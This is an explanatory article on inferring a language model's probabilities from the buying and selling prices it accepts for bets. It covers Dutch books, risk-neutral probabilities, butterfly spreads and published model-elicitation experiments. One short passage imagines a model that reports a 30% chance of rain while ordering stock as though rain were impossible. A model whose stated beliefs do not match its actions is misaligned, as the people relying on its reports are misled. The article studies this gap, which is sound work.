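# Recovering a language model's implied probabilities from the bets it accepts

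## Bets, prices and probabilities

People have long used bets to measure how likely someone thinks an event is. The more a person will pay for a ticket that wins if it rains, the more strongly, other things equal, that person expects rain. Finance applies the same idea to whole markets. A method that Douglas Breeden and Robert Litzenberger published in 1978 recovers a probability distribution for a share's future price from the prices of options, which are contracts whose payoff depends on that future price. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, can also accept or refuse bets that a user offers it. Its answers could in principle replace the market's prices, and the same arithmetic would give a probability distribution over whatever the bets were about. It is harder to say whether that distribution should be called the model's belief. The answer depends on ideas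 about betting from the 1920s and 1930s and on a few definitions from asset pricing.

### The price of a ticket

Take a seaside town with a four-day holiday coming up, and let X be the number of those days on which it rains, anything from 0 to 4. Count the holiday as wet if X is 3 or 4 and as dry otherwise. A ticket pays 1 if the holiday is wet and nothing if it is dry. (The unit could be a pound or a penny. Its size will matter shortly.)

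An agent's *credence* in an event is how strongly the agent believes it will happen, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose a ticket pays 1 if a holiday is wet and 0 otherwise. For someone with credence x in a wet holiday, the ticket's average payoff, weighting each outcome by credence, is x × 1 + (1 − x) × 0 = x. If they care only about average winnings, they will buy the ticket at any price below x and sell it at any price above x, where selling means receiving the price now and paying 1 if the holiday is wet. At a price of exactly x, they will do either.

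Frank Ramsey, in Cambridge in 1926, and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, a few years later, reversed this reasoning. They measured a person's credence by the price at which that person would both buy and sell a ticket. The textbook chapter *Probabilism* compares this to weighing a lump of iron. We take its mass to be the number of standard kilograms that balance it, even though the iron contains no numbers. In betting, the ticket's fixed payout corresponds to the standard kilogram. De Finetti went further. *Arbitrage, Rationality, and Equilibrium* (Nau and McCardle, 1991) sets out his view that the prices are the person's probabilities and that the concept has no meaning beyond that.

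The price someone accepts for a bet on the weather may reflect their love or fear of risk as much as their opinion about the weather. De Finetti raised this objection himself in 1931, in a passage translated in *The birth of (a robust) Arbitrage Theory in de Finetti's early contributions* (Maggis, 2023). He conceded the point for a single bet, but then considered a bookmaker who must accept any bet, on either side, on the same terms. He argued that such a bookmaker must follow the theorems of probability or lose for certain to an opponent who spots the mistake.

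### Dutch books

Suppose the bookmaker prices the ticket on a wet holiday at 0.40 and a matching ticket on a dry one at 0.65. Exactly one of the two will pay. An opponent can sell both to the bookmaker for 1.05, later pay out 1, and keep 0.05 whatever the weather. If the prices were 0.40 and 0.55, the opponent could instead buy both for 0.95 and collect 1. A set of trades at the quoted prices that guarantees a profit is an *arbitrage* or, in betting, a *Dutch book*. With the wet ticket at 0.40, the dry ticket must be priced at 0.60 to prevent a guaranteed profit from either trade.

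Prices are *coherent* when some single probability distribution could produce them. De Finetti's theorem is that prices are coherent exactly when no Dutch book exists against them. Write π(A) for the price of a ticket on the event A, and s for a state, meaning one complete way things could turn out. Then, for a finite number of states:

no Dutch book ⇔ π(A) = Σ q(s) over the states s in A, for some q with every q(s) ≥ 0 and Σ q(s) = 1

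If an agent's prices break the rules of probability, there is a set of trades it will accept that is certain to lose it money. The proof finds such a set for each way of breaking the rules. *Probabilism* gives an example with two events that cannot both happen. An agent prices tickets on them at 0.40 and 0.20, and prices a ticket that pays if either happens at 0.50. Buying the first two tickets amounts to buying the third for 0.60. The agent will also sell the third for 0.50, so it loses 0.10 whatever happens.

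The proof from right to left is shorter. If the prices come from a distribution q, each bet at those prices has an average gain of zero under q, and so does any bundle of them. A bundle that gained in every state would have a positive average, so no such bundle exists. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, Ramsey mentioned the danger of a sure loss only in passing, and Lehman and Kemeny independently proved this direction in 1955. The entry also notes that the loss is certain only if someone places and settles the bets. An agent with incoherent prices, including a language model, can avoid the loss by declining to bet.

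Finance arrived at nearly the same result in the 1970s. The fundamental theorem of asset pricing concerns any traded payoff f, which pays f(s) in state s, where R is 1 plus the riskless rate of interest:

no arbitrage ⇔ π(f) = (1/R) Σ q(s) f(s) for every traded f, for some q with every q(s) > 0 and Σ q(s) = 1

A market offers no arbitrage exactly when there is a probability distribution under which every asset's price equals its average payoff, discounted for interest. Maggis quotes an earlier judgement that this result is de Finetti's theorem "with discounting thrown in", reached about forty years later.

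The finance condition differs slightly from de Finetti's, with ">" in place of "≥", because finance also counts as arbitrage a trade that cannot lose and might win. Suppose a bookmaker gives away wet tickets and charges 1 for dry ones. These prices are coherent by de Finetti's standard, because the holiday may be dry and so the bookmaker faces no sure loss. In finance they allow arbitrage, because a trader who takes the free wet tickets cannot lose and wins if the holiday is wet.

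Real traders rarely buy and sell at the same price. Nau and McCardle therefore give each asset a *buying price*, the most the agent will pay for it, and a *selling price*, the least the agent will accept to supply it. The discounted average under q then only has to lie between these two prices, and usually more than one q satisfies this condition.

### Why a coherent price need not be a credence

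Both theorems give a distribution q without showing that it matches anyone's beliefs. De Finetti's bookmaker has to quote prices that fit some distribution, but that distribution need not be the bookmaker's own opinion about the weather, so the reply to the worry about risk is incomplete.

Part of the gap comes from the size of the stakes. *Probabilism* ends up rejecting the reading of prices as credences, and one of its exercises shows why. Someone owns £1, has credence 1/2 in rain tomorrow, and values money logarithmically, so that doubling their wealth is always worth the same to them. A ticket that pays £1 if it rains costs £0.40. Its expected payoff is £0.50, but this person should refuse it because winning would leave them with £1.60, losing would leave them with £0.60, and the average of the two logarithms is just below log 1, the value of not betting. The most they should pay is about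 £0.38, and the least they should sell for is about £0.62. If the ticket pays only one penny, the two prices are about 0.499 and 0.501 of its face value. Small stakes nearly remove this distortion, and Nau and McCardle include them in their definition of an acceptable gamble.

Even at small stakes, a bettor's prices can differ from their credences if money is worth more to them in one state than in another. Suppose an ice-cream seller has credence 0.25 in a wet holiday, and takings fall so far in the wet that an extra unit of money is worth twice as much to the seller then as in the dry. The seller will therefore pay more than 0.25 for a ticket that pays one unit if the holiday is wet. Weighting each credence by the value of a unit in that state gives 0.25 × 2 = 0.50 for wet and 0.75 × 1 = 0.75 for dry. Dividing by the total of 1.25 gives prices of 0.40 for the wet ticket and 0.60 for the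 dry one. These prices are coherent, but reading 0.40 as the seller's credence in a wet holiday would overstate it by 0.15.

Asset pricing has names for the pieces of this calculation. A *state price* is the price today of one unit paid only if a given state occurs. Chen and Kay (2026), in *Historical Developments in Probability Measures for Asset Pricing*, trace the notion to the economists Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu. State prices add up to the cost of a sure unit, which is less than 1 if the payment comes later. A *risk-neutral probability* is a state price rescaled so that all the states sum to one. The name comes from the fact that an agent with these numbers as credences, and with no feelings about risk, would find the prices fair. The *pricing kernel* is the factor, varying by state, that turns a probability into a state price. With p(s) for the credence in state s, q(s) for the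 risk-neutral probability and m(s) for the kernel, scaled so that q sums to one:

q(s) = p(s) m(s)

For the ice-cream seller, if a sure unit after the holiday costs 0.95 today, the numbers are these:

| State | Credence p | Kernel m | Risk-neutral probability q | State price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wet (X is 3 or 4) | 0.25 | 1.6 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Dry (X is 0, 1 or 2) | 0.75 | 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.57 |

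If the bets settle at once, the discount disappears and the last two columns coincide.

The risk-neutral probability q equals the credence p only when m is 1 in every state, that is, when a unit of payoff has the same value however things turn out. Prices alone do not show whether this condition holds. An umbrella seller who has credence 0.5 in a wet holiday, and who values a unit of payoff in the wet at two-thirds of a unit in the dry, would quote the same prices as the ice-cream seller, 0.40 for wet and 0.60 for dry. This is the basis for the argument that betting for money cannot separate belief from value at all.

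In a market, trading would explain why the two sellers agree on price. Nau and McCardle explain that people who can trade claims on every state keep trading until their risk-neutral probabilities match, even if their credences never do. Option prices can therefore yield one distribution for a whole market. A language model answering a single user has no such market, so any kernel in its answers did not come from trading.

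### Why offer bets to a language model

Asking a model for a probability is far easier than inferring one from its bets, but the answer may be unconnected to what the model does. This matters more now that people let models book things, buy things and change files for them. For example, a model given a forecast for the town might put the chance of a wet holiday at "about 30%", yet order stock for the town's deckchair hire as though rain were impossible. The stated 30% would then be no guide to its conduct, and anyone depending on the orders would want to know the credence that fits those orders.

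Accepting a bet is a choice, and a set of bets on related events can be inconsistent in ways that a single reported probability cannot. The contrast is limited, though, because a model accepts a bet by producing text, just as it reports a probability, and usually nothing of value to the model depends on its answer. Experiments are needed to show whether the probabilities implied by accepted bets differ from those the model reports.

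Chance can also affect a model's answer. The model uses the text so far, which must fit within a limited *context window*, to compute a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). It then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, a step called *sampling*, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The *temperature* setting controls how random the draw is. Near zero, the most likely token is almost always drawn, and higher values make the other tokens more likely to be drawn.

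A model may accept an offer on one run and refuse the same offer on the next, and the frequency with which it accepts is not a credence. If it buys the wet ticket at 0.40 in nine runs out of ten, that shows only that it usually takes the ticket at that price, not that it gives rain a probability of 0.9.

An earlier bet, a remark about the forecast or a change of wording can all shift the probabilities of a model's answer, so prices strictly belong to an *instance*, which is a model together with the particular text in its context window. *Probabilism* mentions a similar case for people. Someone confident of buying no bets today would be foolish to pay nearly full price for a ticket on that proposition, since buying the ticket makes it false. Such cases are rare among people, but every offer made to a language model becomes part of the text it responds to, so an offer about the weather might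 change the credence it was meant to measure.

What must be true for the bets a language model accepts to yield a probability distribution, and what else must be true for that distribution to represent the model's beliefs?

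## How option prices yield a probability distribution

In the 1970s, financial economists used call options to work out what must be true for a set of market prices to yield a probability distribution. A *call option* on a share gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy the share on a fixed date at a fixed price, the *strike*. If the strike is 100 and the share trades at 120 on that date, the holder buys at 100, sells at 120 and keeps 20. If the share trades at 90, the holder lets the option expire and receives nothing.

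If X is the share's price on that date and K is the strike, the option pays max(X − K, 0), which is X − K or zero, whichever is larger. This *call payoff* can be defined for any uncertain number, such as the number of wet days in a holiday. A call with a strike of 2 then pays nothing for two wet days or fewer, 1 for three and 2 for four.

### Differentiating the call price

A share price can take so many values that it is easier to treat it as continuous. Each single value then has a probability of zero, and a *density* q(x) does the work instead: the probability that X lands in a narrow interval around x is about q(x) times the interval's width. By the fundamental theorem of asset pricing, if the market offers no arbitrage, each price is an average payoff under some q, discounted for interest. A call with strike K pays x − K when X ends at some x above K, and nothing otherwise, so

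C(K) = e^(−rT) ∫ (x − K) q(x) dx, taken over all x above K

Here C(K) is the call's price today, T is the time until it pays and r is the riskless interest rate. The factor e^(−rT) is today's price of one unit paid with certainty at that date, and it corresponds to 1/R in the theorem stated earlier.

Now raise the strike by a tiny amount. The call pays that much less in every outcome above K. It also stops paying in the outcomes between the old strike and the new one, but there it was paying almost nothing, so that loss is negligible. The price therefore falls in proportion to the *tail probability*, the probability under q that X ends above K:

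C′(K) = −e^(−rT) Q(X > K)

As the strike goes up, the tail probability falls too, because outcomes just above K drop out of the tail. The rate at which it falls is the density at K. Differentiating a second time gives

C″(K) = e^(−rT) q(K), and so q(K) = e^(rT) C″(K)

On a graph of call prices against strikes, the density q at K is the graph's second derivative at K, scaled up for interest. It is zero where the graph is straight and large where the graph bends sharply. For example, if there is no interest and X is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 4, the call price for a strike K in that range is (4 − K)²/8. Its second derivative is 1/4, which matches the density of X.

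Ait-Sahalia and Duarte give this derivation in *Nonparametric Option Pricing under Shape Restrictions* (2002) and credit the formula to two 1978 papers, one by Breeden and Litzenberger and one by Banz and Miller.

### Narrowing a butterfly

The second derivative is also the price of a combination of options that traders call a *butterfly*. To build one, a trader chooses a small distance h, buys one call at strike K − h and one at K + h, and sells two calls at K.

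If X ends below K − h, none of the calls pays. As X rises from K − h to K, the call with the lowest strike pays, and the butterfly's payoff rises from zero to h. For each further unit X rises above K, the trader gains one unit on that call but loses two on the calls sold, so the payoff falls, reaching zero at K + h. Above K + h, the call with the highest strike also pays, and the gains and losses cancel, so the payoff stays at zero. The graph of the payoff is a triangle with its peak at K, a height of h and a base of 2h, so its area is h².

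The butterfly costs C(K − h) − 2C(K) + C(K + h). With whole-number strikes and h = 1, it behaves like a ticket on a single value. Bahra (1997), in *Implied risk-neutral probability density functions from option prices*, tabulates a butterfly centred on 3, which pays one unit if X is 3 and nothing at any other whole number. No exchange lists such tickets, but a trader can build one from calls.

When X is continuous, a narrower butterfly is less likely to pay and pays less when it does, so its price shrinks towards zero. To get a density out of it, the trader has to buy 1/h² butterflies, which keeps the area under the payoff at exactly 1 however narrow the triangle becomes. As h goes to zero, the cost of this position settles down:

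[C(K − h) − 2C(K) + C(K + h)] / h² → C″(K)

By the theorem, the same cost is also the discounted average of the payoff under q. This equals e^(−rT) times a weighted average of q between K − h and K + h, which tends to e^(−rT) q(K) as h goes to 0. Setting the two expressions for the cost equal in this limit gives q(K) = e^(rT) C″(K) again.

### The purpose of the 1978 paper

Breeden and Litzenberger (1978), in *Prices of State-contingent Claims Implicit in Option Prices*, wanted to value assets, not to find out what anyone believed. Anyone who knew Arrow and Debreu's state prices could value any other asset by multiplying its payoff in each state by that state's price and adding the results, but nobody could look those prices up. In 1976 Stephen Ross showed how to relate them to the prices of call options. Breeden (2024), in *Stock Market Insurance Prices, BL Skew, Conditional Marginal Utilities*,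 credits Ross's paper with inspiring the 1978 solution.

Breeden and Litzenberger (1978) proved that the second derivative of any portfolio's call prices gives the price of a dollar payable on a future date if the portfolio's value then lies between two chosen levels. They applied this result to an economy's total consumption, treated as a portfolio, to value assets with uncertain payoffs at many future dates.

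They also applied it to the Black–Scholes formula, the best-known option-pricing formula, which dates from 1973. Using that formula for options on total consumption implies that people's preferences combine into those of a single investor who is equally averse to risking a given fraction of wealth whether rich or poor.

Bahra points out that the derivation of Breeden and Litzenberger's second-derivative formula requires no assumption about how the share price moves between now and the payment date. The Black–Scholes formula does rely on such an assumption, which forces q to be lognormal (a bell curve in the logarithm of the price). Under Breeden and Litzenberger's formula, q can take whatever shape the prices imply. This makes the formula a plausible candidate for use on a language model, since nobody has a theory of what shape a model's distribution should take.

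### Five states of the weather

In the seaside holiday example, let X be the number of wet days out of four. A bookmaker gives the values 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 risk-neutral probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, and uses them to price calls on X. (These probabilities are unrelated to the ice-cream seller's.) Bets settle at once, so there is no discounting. The call at strike 1 pays 1, 2 or 3 if it rains on two, three or four days, so its price is 0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.1. The same calculation at the other strikes completes the second column of the table. An observer can work out the other two columns from that one alone.

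| Strike K | Call price C(K) | C(K) − C(K+1) | C(K−1) − 2C(K) + C(K+1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 3.0 | 1.0 | |
| 0 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

The third column is the drop in price from one strike to the next, which gives the tail probabilities. At strike 2, for example, the drop is 0.3. Someone who buys the call at 2 and sells the call at 3 gets 1 if there are three or four wet days and nothing otherwise. This is the same payoff as the ticket on a wet holiday, which this bookmaker prices at 0.30.

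The last column shows the price of a butterfly at each strike. At strike 2, for instance, the price is 1.1 − 2 × 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.4. The five prices are 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, the same as the probabilities the bookmaker started from. They match exactly, without taking a limit, because X takes only whole values and each butterfly pays out at only one of them.

A butterfly needs a strike on either side, so the butterfly at 0 requires a call at −1. That call always pays X + 1, the same as the call at 0 plus one sure unit, so it costs 2.0 + 1 = 3.0. The butterfly at 4 requires a call at 5, which can never pay and so costs nothing.

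With these five numbers the observer can price any other bet on X, which is the purpose Breeden and Litzenberger had for state prices. Suppose the town's deckchair hire business wants insurance that pays 2 if it rains on three days and 5 if it rains on all four. At these state prices, the insurance costs 0.2 × 2 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.9. Two calls at strike 2 and one at strike 3 have the same payoff, and they also cost 2 × 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.9. If the bookmaker charged any other price for the insurance, a customer could trade it against the three calls for a guaranteed profit.

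### What each step assumes

Both derivations treat a price as an average payoff under q. This works only if a bundle costs the sum of its parts, a property Ait-Sahalia and Duarte get from the absence of arbitrage. The butterfly depends on this property because nobody quotes a price for the butterfly itself, so the observer has to calculate one from three separate quotes. If the bookmaker gave a discount on calls bought together, the 0.4 in the table would still be calculated correctly, but it would no longer be the price of one unit paid when there are two wet days.

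The minus sign in the butterfly formula represents the sale of the two middle calls. The trader also buys the outer calls, and the formula uses the same quoted prices for buying and selling. Breeden and Litzenberger assumed perfect markets, for which Bahra lists the conditions: no restrictions on short selling, no transaction costs or taxes, and borrowing at the riskless rate.

Even a small gap between the buying and selling prices of calls can leave a wide range of possible values for q. Suppose the bookmaker sells each call at strikes 1, 2 and 3 for 0.02 more than the price in the table and buys it for 0.02 less. A customer then pays 1.12 + 0.12 − 2 × 0.38 = 0.48 to buy the butterfly at strike 2 and receives 1.08 + 0.08 − 2 × 0.42 = 0.32 for selling it. The 0.04 gap on each call becomes a 0.16 gap on the butterfly, so q for two wet days could be anywhere from 0.32 to 0.48.

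The subtraction also requires every quote to come from the same q. Since q(s) = p(s) m(s), this means using one set of credences p and one pricing kernel m for all the strikes. The kernel may vary from state to state, as the ice-cream seller's did, but not from strike to strike. When all three calls in a butterfly are priced with the same q, subtracting cancels everything except the payoff near K. If the middle quote came from a different q, the result would also include the difference between the two distributions, and nobody could separate the two parts. In a market, quotes taken at different times of day can cause this problem. Traders looking for a profit tend to bring inconsistent prices back into line, but no traders correct the quotes of a language model that answers about one strike at a time.

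Finally, taking a second derivative requires a smooth curve with a price at every strike, which for a share means every strike from zero upwards. Exchanges list only some of these strikes, and many different densities fit the same few prices. The weather example needs only six quotes because the number of wet days has to be a whole number.

When all these conditions hold, the formula returns q exactly, but it gives no information about p. As with the ice-cream and umbrella sellers, different credences can produce the same prices. A bookmaker with a credence of 0.2 in each outcome and a kernel of 0.5, 1, 2, 1 and 0.5 would also quote the six prices in the table. In *Beyond Implied Volatility*, Cont describes every asset as having two distributions, one for how its price actually varies and one for pricing options on it. Except in very special cases, the absence of arbitrage is not enough to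 calculate one from the other.

### Working with real quotes

Ait-Sahalia and Duarte say that a researcher can typically observe options at 20 to 50 strikes for a given payment date. Practitioners therefore clean the quotes, fit a smooth curve through them and differentiate the curve.

Cleaning option prices mostly means using prices from the same moment. Bahra recommends the exchange's settlement prices over quotes collected during the day. Another source of error is using the midpoint between the buying and selling prices when no trade is on record.

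The quickest method prices a butterfly at each listed strike, as in the weather example, without using the curve. Bahra used it to compare the distributions for the three-month sterling interest rate on 6 and 8 March 1996. Between those dates, the official UK rate fell by a quarter of a point and US employment figures beat expectations. The resulting histogram is a useful first look, but the method needs evenly spaced strikes and has no systematic way to fill in the tails. Small errors in the quotes can also produce negative probabilities.

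A common way to get a smooth curve uses the Black–Scholes formula, even though few people believe its assumptions. The formula gives an option's price from the share price, the strike, the time left, the interest rate, any dividends and the share's *volatility*, which measures how much its price fluctuates. Everything except the volatility is easy to observe, so practitioners can solve for the volatility that would produce the market price. This volatility would be the same at every strike if the formula's assumptions were true, but in real markets it varies, often in a curve that traders call the *volatility smile*.

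These implied volatilities are easier to fit than the prices because they change more smoothly from strike to strike. The practitioner draws a curve through them, reads off volatilities at many closely spaced strikes, converts these back into call prices and takes second differences. The method does not require the Black–Scholes formula to be right, because it uses the formula only to convert prices into volatilities and back. *Deriving option-implied probability densities for foreign exchange markets*, a Bank of England handbook by Blake and Rule, explains the full procedure for currency options and includes computer code. *Simple and reliable way to compute option-based risk-neutral distributions*, by Malz, is a similar guide from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, designed to avoid negative probabilities.

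Bahra prefers a method that avoids differentiation. It assumes that q is a weighted mixture of two lognormal distributions, which takes five numbers to describe, and searches for the five that best reproduce the observed option prices. The resulting distribution is never negative. It can have two humps, which is useful when traders expect a large move but do not know its direction.

Ait-Sahalia and Lo (1998), in *Nonparametric Estimation of State-Price Densities Implicit in Financial Asset Prices*, instead assumed as little as they could about the shape of q. They used kernel regression, which estimates a curve at each point by averaging nearby observations, giving the nearest ones the most weight. (The "kernel" here is the set of averaging weights, not the pricing kernel.) Smoothing call prices directly, with every relevant variable included, gives estimates too erratic to use. Ait-Sahalia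 and Lo therefore smoothed the implied volatilities, treating them as depending only on the time left and the strike relative to the *forward price* (the price agreed today for delivery on the payment date). They then converted the result to call prices and differentiated twice.

They also worked out how accurate such an estimate is, which a fitted curve alone does not show. When they applied the method to options on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, the resulting density was skewed towards large falls and had fatter tails than a lognormal distribution.

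Assuming so little requires a lot of data. One day's options are too few, and Ait-Sahalia and Duarte warn that adding options from other days risks mixing periods in which the market behaved differently. The combined quotes may then fail the requirement that one q lie behind all of them. Anyone who tried to make up for a language model's noisy answers by collecting more of them in different conversations would face the same problem.

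Smoothing cannot supply information about the tails, which lie beyond the last listed strike. While working at Goldman Sachs in the late 1990s, Litzenberger noticed that curves extended into the tails often gave prices far from those in the market. For this reason, Breeden now stops at the last observed strike. The 2024 article divides the one-year return on the S&P 500 into seven ranges. It prices the middle ranges with butterflies and each end with a spread like the wet-holiday ticket, which gives a single number for the whole tail. For users who need only a summary of q, such as its variance, *Beyond Carr–Madan* (De Vries, 2026) estimates it from the payoffs of traded options. The method's pricing error is guaranteed to be within a constant factor of the smallest those payoffs allow.

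### Reading the results

Central banks regularly use these distributions to follow markets, and Blake and Rule mention equities, oil futures and currencies as examples. A futures price gives only a central figure for a future price, whereas option prices also show how wide the range of outcomes is and whether it leans to one side. Bahra suggests using the distributions to judge whether markets find a monetary policy credible, how they reacted to a particular decision, and whether any prices look wrong.

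Bahra also suggests a practical way to use q even though it is not p. If investors' risk aversion stays about the same from one day to the next, a change in q mostly reflects a change in their beliefs, even though the level of q does not measure those beliefs. This argument is reasonable for quiet days but weakest in a crisis, when risk aversion is likely to change too.

Breeden and Litzenberger (2022), in *Central Bank Policy Impacts on the Distribution of State Prices*, applied their method to interest-rate options in the United States, Britain and the eurozone from 2003 to 2022. They found that central bank interventions shifted the whole distribution as well as the level of rates. They also show mathematically why state prices should be biased estimates of true probabilities, and that for interest rates the bias is sometimes upward and sometimes downward.

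Researchers also use option prices to forecast the market itself, and *Information in derivatives markets* (Martin, 2025) surveys this work. Breeden's measure is the price of a dollar payable after a large fall in the S&P 500 minus the price of a dollar payable after a large rise. It was 1.2 cents in December 2019. By 16 March 2020, as the pandemic reached the United States, it had risen to 44 cents, and the dollar payable after a fall cost 63.2 cents. Breeden interprets such movements as changes in both the risk and investors' aversion to it, so the 63.2-cent price need not mean that investors thought a large fall more likely than not.

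## Asking a language model for buying and selling prices

Exchanges publish option prices all day long. Nobody publishes prices for a language model, so an experimenter has to find them by making offers, as economists have long done with people. Andersen, Fountain and colleagues (2009), in *Eliciting Beliefs*, told each subject about nine bookmakers who would take bets on the same event at different odds. The first bookmaker's odds implied a 0.1 chance of the event, the next one's 0.2, and so on up to 0.9. A subject who cares only about average winnings and has credence 0.75 should back the event with the first seven bookmakers and bet against it with the other two. The switch puts the credence between 0.7 and 0.8. (The events included Donald Rumsfeld resigning by the end of 2006 and, as a question of fact, Madrid being the capital of Portugal.)

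The method needs two changes for a language model. One ticket gives only one probability, so the experimenter offers call options at several strikes to get a whole distribution. The model's answer to the same offer can also change from run to run, so the experimenter looks for the price at which the model accepts about half the time instead of a price at which its answer switches cleanly.

### From offers to a distribution

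Let X again be the number of wet days in the four-day holiday. Of the six call prices in the bookmaker's table, those at −1 and 4 need no asking, which leaves strikes 0, 1, 2 and 3. For each one, the experimenter would do the following:

1. Write a prompt that describes the holiday and the payoff in plain words.
2. Offer the claim to the model at one price from a ladder of prices, and ask it to accept or decline.
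3. Make the same offer many times, always in a fresh context with no earlier offers in it, then move to the next price.
4. Fit a logistic curve (an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1) to the answers and find the price where it crosses one half. This acceptance threshold is the model's buying price.
5. Swap the roles, so that the model receives the price now and owes the payoff later. The threshold is now its selling price.

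Second differences of the prices across strikes then give the risk-neutral probabilities, as they did for the bookmaker.

Fresh contexts matter because earlier bets affect later ones. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models nine contracts in a row, each paying $1 for solving a coding task and costing $1 for failing, and left the earlier results in view. Claude Sonnet 3.5's acceptance rate fell to about half by the fifth contract, while its average stated chance of success fell much less. Accepting fewer contracts was sensible, since it could solve only about half the tasks. However, a curve fitted to offers from one long conversation would mix the prices of several different instances, each with a different set of earlier results in view.

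The fitted curve for buying at price c is

P(buy at c) = 1 / (1 + e^((c − b)/w))

where b is the buying price and w sets how gradually acceptance falls as the price rises. The selling curve has the same shape but rises with the price, and it crosses one half at the selling price a. Here are invented results for the call at strike 2, with 100 fresh contexts for each offer and w = 0.03:

| Price | Times the model buys | Times the model sells |
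|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 97 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 84 | 1 |
| 0.35 | 50 | 3 |
| 0.40 | 16 | 16 |
| 0.45 | 3 | 50 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 84 |
| 0.55 | 0 | 97 |

The buying price is 0.35 and the selling price is 0.45. The model usually neither buys nor sells at 0.40, the price the bookmaker quoted. Testing seven prices in 100 contexts, with two roles and four strikes, takes 5,600 queries.

One half may look like an arbitrary place to cut the curve, but it has a technical advantage. Before sampling, the model computes a score for each possible next token. Suppose it answers with a single token, and let g be the score for "accept" minus the score for "decline". At temperature τ, and ignoring all other tokens,

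P(accept) = 1 / (1 + e^(−g/τ))

This probability is one half when g is zero. Raising the temperature makes the curve shallower and moves the point where it reaches 90%, but doesn't move the midpoint. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, prove that this sampling rule is the same as the logit model that economists have fitted to human choices since the 1970s. The midpoint may shift with temperature if the model writes a sentence or two before answering, because the temperature then also affects those earlier words.

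### The nearest published work

Nobody appears to have published this whole procedure for a language model. The closest precedent is *Cash or Comfort?* (Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues, 2025), which estimates the same kind of acceptance curve but prices inconvenience instead of bets. Six models decided on a user's behalf whether to accept money for waiting, walking, going hungry or receiving a painful shock, and could answer only yes or no. The offers ranged from €0.10 to €1,000 in 100 steps, each repeated five times. A logistic fit then gave the sum at which each model accepted half the time. For an hour's wait, this was €0.20 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and €11.09 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Most of the models switched sharply from no to yes as the money rose, which is encouraging for the method. However, the payoffs were certain, so the prices can't be used to recover probabilities.

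Experiments with actual bets have offered each bet at one price rather than a series of prices. In Barkan and colleagues' experiment, the model stakes $1 to win $1 on each contract, which is equivalent to buying a ticket at half its face value. Accepting the contract shows at most that the model's credence in success is above one half. In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, Todasco (2025) had models make correct-or-incorrect predictions about 100 maths and logic questions and bet an invented currency on each prediction at even odds. Predictions backed by at least 40,000 coins were right about 99% of the time, and those backed by fewer than 1,000 about 74% of the time. Bet size therefore carries information about confidence, but we can't infer a specific credence from it, because the odds never changed and a bettor who cares only about average winnings should stake the maximum whenever its credence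 is above one half.

In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) varied the stakes of coin-flip gambles and fitted a logistic curve to the acceptances. Each gamble had a possible gain of $5 to $14 and a possible loss of $5 to $14. The experimenters supplied the odds, so there was no credence to recover.

### Asking for a price outright

A language model can state a price directly, without responding to thousands of offers. Tak and colleagues asked for prices this way, using small objects such as a mug, a notebook and a raffle ticket. In one prompt, the model had just received the object and had to give the lowest price it would accept for it. In the other, it did not own the object and had to give the highest price it would pay.

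People usually ask more for something they own than they would pay to get it, but for every model tested, the average selling price was below the average buying price. Tak and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful may push them towards prices that sound fair instead of ones that benefit the seller. A trader could buy a mug from such a model and sell it back at a profit, so it is hard to treat these answers as prices at which the model would actually trade.

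A model's description of its own choices can also differ greatly from what it chooses. In *From Model Choice to Model Belief*, Sun and Zhang (2026) had GPT-4o choose between two brands of nappies. Huggies always cost 30 cents each, while the price of Pampers varied from 25 to 40 cents, with 1,000 runs at each price. The model almost always chose Pampers when they were cheaper than Huggies, and about half the time when they cost 34 cents. But when Sun and Zhang asked for the percentage chance that it would choose Pampers, the average answer stayed between 42% and 49% at every price. An experimenter who asked a model how often it would accept a bet could likewise get answers that barely change with the bet's price. This result concerns a model's forecasts of its own purchases, and does not show that its stated probability of rain is wrong.

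### Reading the token probabilities

Some providers reveal the probabilities a model computed for its next token. An experimenter can then look up how likely "accept" was instead of counting acceptances. Sun and Zhang call this quantity "model belief", but for a bet on rain it would be the model's probability of accepting the bet, not its credence in rain.

Sun and Zhang prove that, at temperature 1, averaging token probabilities gives the same result in the long run as counting choices. At that temperature, the model picks each option with exactly the probability it computed for that option, given the words it has written so far (leaving out tokens that are not options). Averaging those probabilities over many runs with different opening words therefore gives the overall frequency of each choice. The average settles in far fewer runs than the count. To estimate GPT-4o's sensitivity to price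 within 10% and with 95% confidence, Sun and Zhang needed 5 runs at each price using token probabilities and 93 using choices. A similar reduction would cut the 5,600 weather queries to about 300.

Making the model answer in one word ensures that the relevant token comes first, but it can also change the behaviour being measured. When Sun and Zhang did this, the demand curve became noticeably sharper. Models that reason at length before answering pose another problem, because the reasoning may be hidden and may settle the choice long before the final word. Repeated offers are slower, but they work with any model and record its actual choices.

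### How a gap widens the distribution

The arithmetic behind the butterfly assumes that anyone can buy and sell at the same price, which is not true at a betting shop. Andersen and colleagues take William Hill's odds for the winner of a group at the 2006 football World Cup and convert them into probabilities: 0.64 for England, 0.33 for Sweden, 0.13 for Paraguay and 0.03 for Trinidad and Tobago. Before rounding, these add up to 1.125. The extra 0.125 is the bookmaker's margin. Dividing each probability by 1.125 removes the margin and lowers England's probability to 0.57. This correction assumes that the margin is the same proportion of every price.

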